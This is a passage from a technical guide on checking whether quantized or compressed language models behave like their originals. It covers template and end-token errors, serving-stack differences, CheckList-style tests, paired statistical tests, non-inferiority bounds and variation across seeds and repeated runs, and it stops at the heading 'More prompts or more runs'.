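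It's best to compare token IDs first, because this also reveals most template errors. Comparing the prompts as text isn't enough, since identical text can correspond to different tokens. In Pape and colleagues' tests, Ollama added its start token even though the researchers had applied the template themselves and requested that the prompt be passed through unchanged. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes a request option, `"return_token_ids": true`, that returns the exact token IDs of the prompt and output.

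The prompts for this check should include long conversations with earlier tool calls, because two of the three Kimi K2 faults involved the conversation history. LMSYS (2026) warns that templates trim whitespace and rearrange reasoning text, so the token IDs for an old message can change when the software reapplies the template on a later turn. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that a missing newline or a trailing space can significantly degrade a model trained on slightly different text. To prevent this, its developers check after every generation step that the rebuilt conversation exactly matches the stored one.

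The original and compressed models can also share a faulty template. On the Hugging Face page of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, a contributor reported that the default template offered the model an output channel meant for tool calls even when the request contained no tools. Removing that channel in such cases raised the score on simple Python function calls from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used benchmark, from 1.8% to 36.6%. A compressed model tested with the corrected template would have looked far better than the original tested with the default one.

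Sampling settings need the same care because engines have different defaults. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, list the values that apply to a small Llama 3.2 model when the caller sets nothing:

| Engine | Temperature | Top-p | Repetition penalty | Token cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 0.8 | 0.90 | 1.1 | none |
| vLLM | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 (off) | 16 |
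| Transformers | 0.6 | 0.90 | 1.0 (off) | 20 |

Top-p limits sampling to the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches the given value. Mistakes with these settings are common. Users reported odd benchmark scores for Kimi models on other companies' services, and Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of these cases to misused decoding parameters. The developers' newer verifier runs benchmarks only after every parameter check passes.

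A low token cap can produce errors that look like bad decisions. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports a BFCL test with a 200-token cap, in which 352 of 500 outputs from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model ended while the model was still reasoning. The parser took the first tool named in the unfinished reasoning as the model's choice. All 61 errors initially reported for that model came from such outputs. If compression makes a model reason longer, the same cap cuts off more of its answers, so an equal cap is fair only if it lets both models finish.

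The tool-call parser often has to match the model as well as the engine. *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model* (2026) found that vLLM rejects tool requests until the operator enables them and specifies a parser, while SGLang, another serving engine, accepts the requests but returns the calls as plain text. The launch command in vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) specifies one parser for tool calls and another for reasoning. An operator who copies this command for the original model but omits the parser flags for the compressed one will record no tool calls from the compressed model.

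Constrained decoding can hide a model's mistakes, so using it for only one of the two models distorts the comparison. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, Wang and Sang (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B programming problems and a tool for testing its code. On 22 of 100 problems, the model tried to call the function it was supposed to write. Strict schema enforcement eliminated these calls and raised the number of solved problems from 44 to 61.

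Even within one engine, the choice of routines can change a model's output. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that changing only the code that computes attention altered the text on 39 to 55% of prompts. Using the same engine version for both models removes one source of such differences.

### Errors that enter when a file is converted

Many quantized models come as GGUF files, the format of the open-source engine llama.cpp. The original model's settings are usually spread over several files, including `tokenizer_config.json` and `generation_config.json`. A converter copies some of these settings into the GGUF file along with the weights. If it copies the wrong end token, the engine may not stop when the model finishes its turn.

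In 2024, a user reported in *stop token fix?*, a discussion on the page of a converted Llama 3 8B, that the model would finish its answer, add the word "assistant" and start another round. The file listed the stop token as 128001, which marks the end of a text, but the chat version of Llama 3 ends its turns with 128009. Another participant posted a one-line command to correct the number, and the uploader made the change and uploaded the files again. In a test posted afterwards, even a 2-bit version ended its reply properly. A tester who had compared the first files with the original might have blamed quantization for severe runaway continuation, although the cause was a wrong token number stored outside the weights.

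The wrong number probably came from the original's configuration. In *perfect upload. stop conversation when finished*, someone else converting Llama 3 found that the output stopped only after they changed the end token in `tokenizer_config.json` before conversion. Copies made before the original is corrected still need to be converted again. compilade asked the uploader of another model to do this in *Wrong EOS token has been fixed in upstream tokenizer_config.json, consider reconverting*, because its GGUF file still held the old value.

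An inference engine may ignore the end token listed in a model's file. In *fix(gguf): Use EOS token ID from GGUF metadata instead of HF tokenizer*, kitaekatt describes a Gemma 3 file that correctly listed 106 as the end token, but vLLM stopped only at token 1, so the model kept producing token 106 until it reached the length cap. A tester should read the end-token IDs in the files and also send the running server a few questions with one-sentence answers. If the replies run to the cap, the list of end tokens is the first thing to check.

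The original model's configuration can also omit a stop token. According to a proposed correction on the page of Microsoft's phi-4, the model ends its turns with either of two tokens, but its configuration listed only one. After the sentence "The capital of France is Paris.", the unlisted token had a probability of 0.72 and the listed one 0.27. With greedy decoding, the model therefore missed its stopping point every time and continued with unrelated text. If a converter listed both tokens for the compressed model, compression would seem to have fixed the problem.

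Converted files can also lack the chat template. In *eos/eom token issue, or possibly chat template?*, astcan found that a quantized version of GLM-4.6 kept writing after its answer, producing the user's next message and then a reply to it. The uploader, who had modified the model before quantizing it, discovered that the template had not been copied with the other files. Replacing the first part of the quantized file fixed the problem. Unsloth, which makes software for training and exporting models, says an incorrect chat template is the most common reason an exported model performs badly on another platform.

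### Separating compression from the serving stack

Full matching is sometimes impossible, for example because the production engine can't run the original's file format. The tester can still separate the causes with four runs, using the original and the compressed weights on both a reference stack and the production stack. A stack is the engine together with its template, parser and settings. The reference stack should run the original correctly, and ideally it is the developer's own. For gpt-oss, *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* (Kundel, 2025) provides a test for this. A sound implementation should show no invalid requests and pass more than 90% of the tool-calling checks.

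Suppose the four runs give these shares of valid tool calls on 1,000 requests that need one:

| | Reference stack | Production stack |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 96% | 78% |
| Compressed weights | 94% | 70% |

A team that compared only the original on the reference stack with the compressed model in production would see a drop of 26 points and might blame compression for all of it. But the original alone loses 18 points when it moves to production. Compression costs 2 points on the reference stack and 8 in production, so the remaining 6 points appear only when both change:

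interaction = (70 − 78) − (94 − 96) = −6

The team should first repair the production stack, since the original model fails there as well. They should then repeat all four runs, because the drop caused by compression in production may shrink to 2 points once the prompts are right.

Other results call for different repairs. In this table, each row is a separate invented case, with the original's result first and the compressed model's second:

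| Reference stack | Production stack | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 96%, 95% | 71%, 70% | The production stack |
| 96%, 80% | 95%, 79% | The compressed weights |
| 96%, 95% | 95%, 70% | The compressed file's settings, or the way the production engine runs it |
| 96%, 80% | 96%, 95% | Compression damage that production hides, perhaps through constrained decoding |
| 96%, 80% | 0%, 0% | A broken production interface, which hides any compression damage |

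In the third case, the team can copy the original's template and end tokens into the compressed file and run it again. If the loss remains, the next possible cause to check is the engine's low-bit routines. The last case can mislead the team because the two models agree perfectly in production. Wang and Sang saw something similar with five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of programming models. With a mismatched parser, the server reported zero tool calls for every size, although up to 80 of 100 outputs contained text that looked like a call.

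Differences between the four runs are meaningful only if they exceed the noise floor. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) could distinguish every effect of 4-bit quantization from the differences between repeat runs, but on a 27-billion-weight model it couldn't distinguish the effect of changing the engine from that of 8-bit quantization. It tested only one type of device, so the noise floor may differ on others.

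If the reference stack can't read the compressed file, the team can convert the rounded weights back to 16 bits and load those. This preserves the rounding errors in the weights but leaves out any effect of low-bit activations or special routines. Pape and colleagues converted in the other direction, turning their original models into 16-bit GGUF files to run them on llama.cpp. The production column matters most for the release because it compares what users would get from either model. The reference column helps explain a bad result and may reveal damage that doesn't show up on the production stack.

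Once the four runs point to the stack, the obvious next step is to replace its parts one at a time, but this can mislead. Wang and Sang ran a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5-Coder on 200 BFCL requests with two templates and two parsers, and counted the responses from which the server could read a call:

| | Original template | Replacement template |
|---|---|---|
| Original parser | 0 | 0 |
| Replacement parser | 0 | 196 |

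If someone replaced the template, saw no improvement and restored the old one before replacing the parser, they would conclude that neither was at fault. Reading the raw output would have been a faster way to find the problem. When a separate program checked 100 of the responses that the server had reported as containing no calls, it found 97 calls that fitted their schemas.

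## Writing a behavioural requirement as a test that can fail

Once only the weights differ between the two runs, the tester has to decide which results would count as damage. "The output should stay well formed" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which result would contradict it. Two broken outputs in a thousand could be disastrous for one program and routine for another.

Testing language models against lists of specific requirements goes back to CheckList, a method with accompanying software. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) took the idea from software engineering, where testers often check what a program does without looking at its code. The paper applied CheckList to models that classify text or answer questions about it. One of these, BERT, correctly judged the sentiment of 91.5% of the benchmark sentences containing a negation, but failed on 84.8% of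 simple test sentences built like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't".

### Three kinds of test

CheckList has three test types. A minimum functionality test is a set of easy cases where the right behaviour is known. An invariance test changes the input in a way that shouldn't matter and checks that the result stays the same. A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should push the result in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive, but it did in 34.6% of cases with Google's commercial model.

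All three carry over to a compressed model:

| Test type | Prompts | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Easy questions that ask for a one-word answer | The model ends its turn within 20 tokens |
| Invariance | The same weather question, with the tool list in two different orders | The model calls the same tool both times |
| Directional expectation | A request with and without "in at most two sentences" | The added words don't make the answer longer |

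The tester runs each test on both the original and the compressed model, since the original may fail it too. An invariance test here compares two outputs of one model, while the relative invariants described earlier compare the compressed model with the original.

Invariance and directional tests need no answer key, so they also work on unlabelled real requests. For tests that do need one, CheckList offers templates. A tester writes "What is the temperature in {city}?" once, and the software fills in a few hundred cities.

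*AutoTestForge* (2025) reports that others have since adapted CheckList to hate speech detection, machine translation, clinical text and 12 languages. It also describes newer tools that use language models to reduce the work of writing templates. Metamorphic testing, the software engineering technique behind invariance and directional tests, addresses the many cases where the right output is unknown, ambiguous or too expensive to obtain. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the oracle problem.

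The main weakness of this technique is false alarms, as its largest trial shows. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 such relations from the literature and ran 36 of them on three models, in about 561,000 tests. On average 18% failed, but the researchers read 937 of the failures and found that only about 60% were real faults. A false alarm can occur when, for instance, swapping in a synonym changes what a sentence means. False alarms were far more common in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026), which turned the safety claims in models' documentation into tests and searched for reworded prompts that made a model comply where it had refused before. Automatic classifiers flagged 312 cases, of which human readers confirmed 19.

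Comparing two models reduces this problem, because both tend to fail a badly built test case. The comparison doesn't help when the checking program misreads outputs and the two models word theirs differently. Someone should therefore read a sample of the failures before anyone acts on the count.

### Seven decisions to make before the run

A test can fail only if the tester has settled in advance what failure is. Here is the vague wish about well-formed output as a complete test, for an invented program that extracts orders from customers' emails and retries once when the JSON is invalid:

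| Part | Decision |
|---|---|
| Prompt set | 1,000 emails drawn at random from last month's traffic |
| Decoding settings | Greedy, token cap of 2,000, constrained decoding off |
| Event counted | The complete output fails to parse or breaks the schema, or reaches the cap |
| Comparison | The original model on the same emails and the same serving stack |
| Tolerance | At most 2 percentage points more invalid outputs than the original |
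| Sample size | All 1,000 emails, with no early stop and no extension |
| Blocking result | The 95% upper limit on the increase is 2 points or more |

The tolerance has to depend on how the model is used. This team can accept two extra retries per hundred emails, but a program without retries would need a stricter limit. If the product uses constrained decoding, the team should also test with it turned on, because that is the output customers get.

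The event needs the most care. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, reports that changing only the rule for extracting the final answer from the same outputs moved one model's GSM8K accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%. A tester who settles such a rule after seeing the outputs can largely choose the verdict. Where a program can check the event, it is usually a better choice than a language model grader. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) cites the weaknesses of such graders, including a preference for longer answers, as a reason to use them as only one of several kinds of check.

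It also helps to break something on purpose and check that the test fails. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes doing this with a system that handles support tickets. Removing key safety constraints from the prompt lowered the share of outputs that complied with policy by 97 percentage points on one dataset and 93 on another, so the release checks failed as they should. For a compressed model, the tester could set the wrong end token or leave out the chat template. A test that still passes after either change isn't measuring what the tester thinks it is.

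The original model must also be able to pass the test, because if it already fails most cases, compression can cause few new failures. Kennedy and Kennedy made this a condition of their test for invented steps. They would declare the run uninformative unless the original listed few foreign steps and recalled a usable share of the right ones.

Some failures are so complete that a very small test finds them. In *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task*, Patodiya (2026) tested 24 quantized files of a programming model from Ollama's public registry on 542 tasks. One 3-billion-weight file solved seven of them, while a slightly larger file of the same model solved 366. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) found five non-functional files still available two months after its first survey. It proposes a first screen of 15 programming tasks. A file passes if it solves at least nine,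 and generating the answers takes about 30 seconds. This is a good first test, but a model that breaks one output in fifty would easily pass it.

### What a run without failures proves

For an absolute requirement, such as "every tool call names a listed function", the best possible result is no failures at all. That still leaves some room for failures that didn't happen to occur. If the true failure rate is *p* and the prompts are independent, the chance of *n* clean outputs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

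(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If all n outputs in a test are clean, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, where the 3 comes from −ln 0.05 = 2.996. With 100 clean outputs, the failure rate could still be about 3%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1%, a tester needs 299 clean outputs, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. To show that it is below one in a thousand, a tester needs 2,995.

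This test can block good models. A model that fails on average once in a thousand outputs is well within a 1% limit, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 outputs. A longer run that allows some failures is less likely to block such a model. With one failure allowed, the tester needs 473 outputs for the same 1% bound.

The tester has to choose between these plans before the run starts. Suppose someone plans for 299 prompts, sees one failure, and then extends the run to 473, hoping to see no more. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% now has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%. The bound also applies only to the kind of prompt in the sample. If the 299 prompts are all short English questions, the bound doesn't cover long German ones. And 299 variants of one template are not 299 independent prompts, an issue that belongs in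 the discussion of repeated runs.

### Counting breaks and repairs

Most requirements on a compressed model are relative to the original, so the tester runs both models on the same prompts. Suppose the original returns valid JSON for 980 of the 1,000 emails and the compressed model for 966. The net loss of 14 comes from 18 outputs that became invalid and 4 that became valid.

The paired test described earlier is a form of the exact McNemar test, named after the statistician who published the original method in 1947. It uses only the flips, here 22, and treats each one as the toss of a fair coin. The two-sided *p*-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 4:

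*p* = 2 × [C(22,18) + C(22,19) + C(22,20) + C(22,21) + C(22,22)] / 2²² = 2 × 9,109 / 4,194,304 ≈ 0.004

C(22,18) is the number of ways to choose 18 of the 22 flips. A split this uneven would occur by chance about four times in a thousand, so the compressed model almost certainly produces more invalid JSON. Kübler and colleagues use the one-sided test, which counts only splits in the harmful direction and halves the *p*-value to 0.002. This test is reasonable if the tester wants to know only whether the model got worse and chose the test before the run.

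Treating the two runs as separate samples would waste much of this evidence. A standard test comparing 980 out of 1,000 with 966 out of 1,000 gives a *p*-value of 0.053, which many testers would report as no significant difference. That test allows for the possibility that one model received harder emails than the other, which can't happen when both read the same ones.

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) notes that its five pairs per task violate this assumption, so it also counts the tasks that gained or lost.

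### Showing that a loss is small enough

A small test can easily miss real damage. If the team had used only 200 emails and seen 8 breaks and 3 repairs, the *p*-value would be 0.23, but the observed loss would be 2.5 points and the true loss could plausibly be as high as 5.2. The team could correctly report no significant difference, but that would be a poor reason to release the model. Worse, a team that wants this result can get it by testing less.

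A non-inferiority test turns the burden of proof around. It starts from the assumption that the compressed model is worse by at least the tolerance, and the model passes only if the data rule this out. With *b* breaks and *c* repairs among *n* prompts:

loss = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

95% upper limit = loss + 1.645 × standard error

For 18 breaks and 4 repairs in 1,000, the loss is 1.4 points, the standard error is 0.47 and the upper limit is 2.2. The model fails because the upper limit exceeds the team's tolerance of 2 points, even though the observed loss does not. With a tolerance of 3 points, it would pass despite strong evidence that it is worse than the original.

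The second outcome is possible because McNemar's test checks whether there is a loss, while the non-inferiority test checks whether the loss is small enough to accept. In *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of English and Korean puzzles, four models had significantly different scores in the two languages, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, well inside the tolerance of 10.

An equivalence test limits the change in both directions. It consists of two one-sided tests, and the model passes when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −*τ* and +*τ*, where *τ* is the tolerance. A non-inferiority test is enough for broken JSON, where only an increase is a problem, but equivalence fits refusals better because a shift in either direction may be unwelcome. Breaks and repairs cancel out in both non-inferiority and equivalence tests, so the tester needs a separate limit on flips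 if they matter.

Patodiya applied both tests to 4-bit files of the programming model, using a tolerance of 3 points. The reference was the 16-bit version, or the 8-bit one for the largest model. The last column applies a tolerance of 2 points to the same intervals:

| Model size | Loss at 4 bits, in points (90% interval) | Tolerance of 3 points | Tolerance of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3.3 (0.9 to 5.7) | Not shown | Not shown |
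| 1.5 billion | −0.2 (−2.6 to 2.2) | Equivalent | Not shown |
| 3 billion | −1.3 (−3.1 to 0.6) | Non-inferior | Non-inferior |
| 7 billion | 0.7 (−1.1 to 2.6) | Equivalent | Not shown |

The smallest model's loss was not significant after correction for testing four sizes (*p* = 0.142, or 0.036 uncorrected), yet the true loss could be nearly 6 points. The last column shows why testers have to set the tolerance before seeing the data. Patodiya states that the 3-point tolerance was chosen after seeing the data, and with a 2-point tolerance only one of the four files would have passed.

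The formula for the upper limit is unreliable when there are very few flips. If there are none, it gives an absurd limit of zero, whereas the 3/*n* rule gives a sensible upper bound on the share of outputs that break. For small but non-zero counts, a paired score test, which Patodiya also ran, is safer.

How many prompts are enough depends mainly on how often the two models differ. Singh gives a planning formula, in which *d* is the share of prompts that flip:

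*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *d* / *τ*²

In 1,707 published comparisons of quantized models with their originals, the median *d* was 12%. At that median, a test with a tolerance of 2 points needs 1,855 prompts, and halving the tolerance to 1 point quadruples the number to 7,420. A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily need more questions. At a tolerance of 2 points, MMLU needs 2,164 and the harder GPQA needs 749, because fewer GPQA answers flip.

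Singh presents these as sizes for an equivalence test with an 80% chance of success when the models are truly equal. The formula gives 80% for a non-inferiority test, but an equivalence test has to succeed on both sides, which lowers the chance to 60%. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 in the formula restores the 80% but requires 39% more prompts.

Both versions assume no true loss, and the test needs many more emails if there is one. If 2% of the order emails flip and the models are equally good, about 310 emails are enough to show non-inferiority at 2 points. But if the true loss is 1.4 points, it is only 0.6 points below the tolerance, and the team would need about 3,400 emails.

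Many evaluations are too small to show whether a compressed model matches its original. Among 309 of Singh's comparisons involving a newer generation of quantized Llama 3.1 models, 17% showed equivalence within 2 points, 6% showed a significant difference, and 78% showed neither. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none stated a tolerance in advance.

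A plan should say what happens after an unclear result. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) defined three verdicts before its runs: equivalent, meaningfully worse and inconclusive. Every result for an individual model was inconclusive. For a release, an inconclusive result should block the compressed model by default, since the original is still available. The team can then run a new, larger test on fresh prompts.

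### Choosing the prompts

Only a random sample of real requests can be used to estimate directly how often users will meet a failure. The sample should include the complete conversations, with their system prompts and tool lists. But most real requests are easy, so a sample of practical size contains few where compression could change the result.

Boundary cases, prompts on which the original model only just decides one way, make up for this. To find them, Kübler and colleagues ran the original Llama 3.1 8B ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, at a temperature of 0.3. They then removed the questions that had the same result every time, which were nearly half of the set. The remaining 6,807 questions accounted for 86% of the flips that 4-bit quantization caused.

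The other 14% are questions on which the original was steady and the compressed model still changed, so a test made up only of boundary cases would miss them. Selecting a set with more flips also inflates the percentages. If the 18 breaks and 4 repairs came from 500 selected emails, the same model would show a loss of 2.8 points instead of 1.4, with the same McNemar *p*-value. A tolerance written for real traffic therefore doesn't apply to a selected set, and the two sets need separate results.

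Boundary cases can also come from the format of a request. Examples are an empty field, a quotation mark inside a string, two tools with similar names, or a request that a policy barely permits. Testers often know from old bug reports where their product is fragile.

Long inputs need their own group of prompts because short ones barely test some parts of a compressed model. Every token in the conversation adds an entry to the attention cache, so if the cache holds rounded numbers, a reply to a 50,000-token conversation depends on far more of them than a reply to a single question. Long outputs are also more likely to contain a fatal error. If the model makes one such error per 100,000 tokens on average, a 100-token reply goes wrong 0.1% of the time and a 10,000-token reply 9.5% of the time. The lengths in the main sample should match the traffic, and the conversations in the extra group should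 be close to the longest the product accepts.

### Failures that nobody thought of

A checklist can find only the problems its author thought to look for. Kennedy and Kennedy found invented steps that had passed the usual acceptance checks because none of those checks involved carrying out a procedure. Ribeiro and colleagues also state that a model may pass their simple fairness tests and still be unfair.

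A good list does help people think of more things to test, though. In a study by Ribeiro and colleagues, 18 participants each had two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without guidance covered about three capabilities and found 2.2 significant bugs on average. Those with CheckList's list of capabilities and its templates covered nearly eight and found 6.2. Each group had only six people, but the gap is large.

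Distance measures are a broader safeguard because they detect any change in the model's probabilities, whether or not someone has written a test for it. But they don't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared KL divergence with benchmark scores for 28 quantized versions of one Qwen model. Across all 28, larger divergence went with lower scores (a correlation of −0.72). Among the versions that scored close to the original, which are the ones a team would consider releasing, the correlation was 0.00. Within that group, divergence still tracked how often a version disagreed with the original (a correlation of 0.94), but not whether the disagreements were for the worse. For a second model, the correlation with disagreement was weaker, at 0.55.

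Behavioural tests are still necessary when the divergence or total variation is low. These measures are more useful for deciding which outputs to read. A tester can rank real prompts by how much the two models differ on them, then read both outputs for the top fifty. This has a good chance of revealing a new kind of failure, and the tester can then write a test for it and run that test on fresh prompts.

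Reading a random sample of real traffic covers failures that the ranking misses. The 3/*n* rule applies here too. If a reader checks 299 of the compressed model's outputs and finds no faults, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its outputs contain any fault the reader would recognise, including faults nobody had listed. Ideally, the reader doesn't know which model wrote each output. After release, the team can keep checking by sending a small share of live requests to both models and comparing the results.

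Traffic alone doesn't replace the list either. The team behind Microsoft's sentiment analysis service had spent years adding bugs that its many customers reported to its benchmarks. In a CheckList session of about five hours, the team still found many bugs it hadn't known about.

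## Measuring variation across seeds and repeated runs

The order-email test ran each model once and found 18 breaks and 4 repairs. A second run might give 15 and 6, even with the same two files and the same 1,000 emails.

Results can move for five reasons, and each needs a different kind of repetition to measure it:

| Source of variation | What changes | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling seed | The random draws that pick each token | Run the same file again with other seeds |
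| Numerical differences | Rounding in the engine, which depends on the batch and the hardware | Run it again with greedy decoding, after a restart and under normal load |
| Test items | Which prompts happen to be in the sample | Resample the prompts |
| Calibration seed | The sample text that the quantizer uses | Quantize the original again |
| Training seed | Starting values and order of the data in distillation or quantization-aware training | Train again |

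Quantization-aware training continues a model's training while simulating the rounding, so that the weights adapt to it. Changing the calibration or training seed produces a different file. A team that will ship one particular file can ignore both seeds, because their effects are already fixed in the file's weights. The seeds matter to a team that plans to rebuild the file for each new version of the model, or that wants to know whether a published method will work as well a second time.

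### Why greedy decoding can give different answers

Greedy decoding removes the random draws, yet the same prompt can still produce different text on a busy server. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, blames mainly the changing load on the server, in an article that the programmer Willison quotes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same mechanism:

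1. The server groups requests into a batch, so the batch size depends on how many other people are using it.
2. The batch size determines how the processor splits its long sums into blocks.
3. A different split adds the same numbers in a different order. Because the processor rounds as it adds, the totals differ slightly.
4. The differences pass through the remaining layers and reach the logits.
5. Where the top two logits nearly tie, the change can reverse their order, and greedy decoding then picks the other token.

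Rounding makes the order of addition matter in step 3. BF16, a common 16-bit format, has so few digits that between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two ones first gives 2, and adding that to 256 gives 258. Engines usually keep more digits while they add, which reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

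*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) compares the tokens that a half-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model chooses at 32,640 positions, computed once alone and once in a batch of 32. No choices changed in 32-bit arithmetic, 45 changed in FP16, and 320, or about 1%, changed in BF16, which is also a 16-bit format but keeps fewer digits than FP16. If changes were independent, a rate of 1% per token would give a 100-token reply a 63% chance of at least one change.

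*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) confirms that numerical differences, like compression errors, matter only where several tokens have similar probabilities. It also finds that numerical differences grow with batch size, whereas *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* counted the same number of flips at batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64. Testers should therefore use the batch sizes that will be used in production.

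As a remedy, LMSYS describes routines whose results don't depend on the batch size. Turning them on for both models removes this source of noise from the comparison, but the results apply to production only if production uses them too.

Servers can also store the results for the start of a prompt and reuse them when another request starts the same way. In *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), turning on this prefix reuse changed an agent's course of action in 36.2% to 91.2% of episodes, depending on the configuration. With reuse off, repeat runs were identical.

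A repeat run can reproduce every output and still hide variation, though. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested quantized Polish models as agents, using greedy decoding. Some prompts occurred twice within a run, and only 100 of 180 such pairs produced the same raw output. Yet when the researchers repeated 80 tasks in a later session, with a newer graphics driver, every output matched the earlier one. The likely explanation is that earlier requests affect later ones and both sessions sent them in the same order. Shuffling the requests between runs can reveal this variation.

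### Measuring the noise floor

To measure the noise floor, a tester runs the original at least twice on the same prompts and counts the decisions that change. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* did this on 2,400 questions with two models from Cloudflare that pick one option from a fixed list. Each number below is a count of changed decisions:

| Comparison | 9-billion-weight model | 27-billion-weight model |
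|---|---|---|
| Original, llama.cpp restarted | 0 | 0 |
| Original, vLLM restarted | 0 | 4 |
| 8-bit version (FP8), vLLM restarted | 5 | 0 |
| 4-bit version (NVFP4), vLLM restarted | 20 | 22 |
| Original, batches of 8 instead of 1 | 8 | 15 |
| Original against 8-bit version, both on vLLM | 51 | 39 |
| Original against 4-bit version, both on vLLM | 139 | 136 |

Quantizing to 4 bits changes six or seven times as many decisions as restarting the 4-bit version does, so the effect of quantization is clear. The effect of a change that altered only 30 decisions would be much less clear. The zeros for llama.cpp fit the explanation above, because that server handled one request at a time and its batch never varied. vLLM had 16 requests in progress at once, so its restart figures include differences in batching.

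A single repeat isn't enough to measure the noise between runs. When the researchers started the larger model's 4-bit version a third time, it differed from the second start on 4 decisions and from the first on 22. Comparing only the second and third starts would have understated the noise more than fivefold. The researchers recommend repeating the quantized version's run several times and reporting the largest difference between any two runs. They found that one model's noise figures didn't apply to the other, so each compressed file needs its own repeats.

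The noise floor also helps in choosing a tolerance. If the tolerance is below the noise floor, even the original model will sometimes fail the test. Kimi's developers used repeat runs to set a tolerance for tool calls.

### How far scores move between seeds

Sampling adds much more variation, especially on small test sets. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion weights 20 times each, changing only the sampling seed. The smallest test sets were two maths competitions, AIME 2024 with 30 problems and AMC 2023 with 40. The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points.

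The upper figure of 15 looks wrong. On 30 problems, the standard deviation between independent runs can't be much above 9.1 points, the value for a model with a 50% chance of solving each problem. The 15 may be the gap between the best and worst runs. In the main results, which use ten seeds per model, the largest standard deviation on AIME 2024 is 8.9.

Variation across seeds can be large enough to mislead people. The OpenRS paper reported gains of 10 to 15% on maths benchmarks from further training a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged over seeds, they found no significant gain, and two other training methods did no better. The starting model's scores had a standard deviation of 4.8 points on AIME 2024 and 0.3 on the 500-problem MATH-500. They recommend at least ten seeds for small benchmarks. Lowering the temperature also reduces the variation,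 but it lowered accuracy in their tests, and a team that lowers it only for testing isn't measuring the model at the settings its users will get. The study didn't test quantized models or compare any model with an uncompressed original.

Training seeds can matter far more than sampling seeds. *Projected Distillation* (Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger model to correct a student's failed answers, then trains the student on the corrections. Three 8-billion-parameter students, trained identically except for the seed, scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on MATH-500. The student scored 70.9% before training, so an experiment with only one seed could have shown a gain of 4 points or a loss of more than half the score. Repeated evaluations of the first student had a standard error of only 0.3 points. The result is a warning about distillation, but these students were not compressed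 from a larger model, so it doesn't show how large the effect will be for compressed models.

Other training studies found smaller effects. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between training seeds was about twice the usual error bar. *zip2zip++* (2026) shortens token sequences and leaves the weights at full size. Two runs of its recipe scored 67.8% and 66.0% on GSM8K but differed on 240 of the 1,319 problems. Recording the seed may not help a team rebuild the same model. *AQLoRA* (2026), which fine-tunes quantized models, found that three runs with one seed varied about as much as six runs with different seeds (standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.25 points), because the training routines weren't deterministic. It is therefore safest to keep the model file that passed the tests.

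Calibration seeds seem to matter little at 4 bits. *REAL-Q* (2026) quantized a 0.6-billion-weight Qwen3 model five times, each with a different sample of Wikipedia text. Perplexity ranged from 21.57 to 21.68, and KL divergence from 0.0679 to 0.0692. The paper's main results use the seed that happened to be best on both measures, by a tiny margin. Both measures are averages, so the five quantized models could still give different answers to the same prompt.

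The choice of calibration text matters more at 2 bits than at 4. In *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization*, Jiang, Chen and Tian (2026) quantized six models with four calibration seeds per setting. With SignRound V2, adding training questions from benchmarks to the general text raised average accuracy by 1.83 points at 2 bits and by 0.01 at 4 bits. These figures are averages over the seeds, and the confidence intervals describe differences between models, so they don't measure how much scores vary between seeds. They suggest that anyone building a 2-bit model should try several calibration samples before trusting a score.

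### More prompts or more runs

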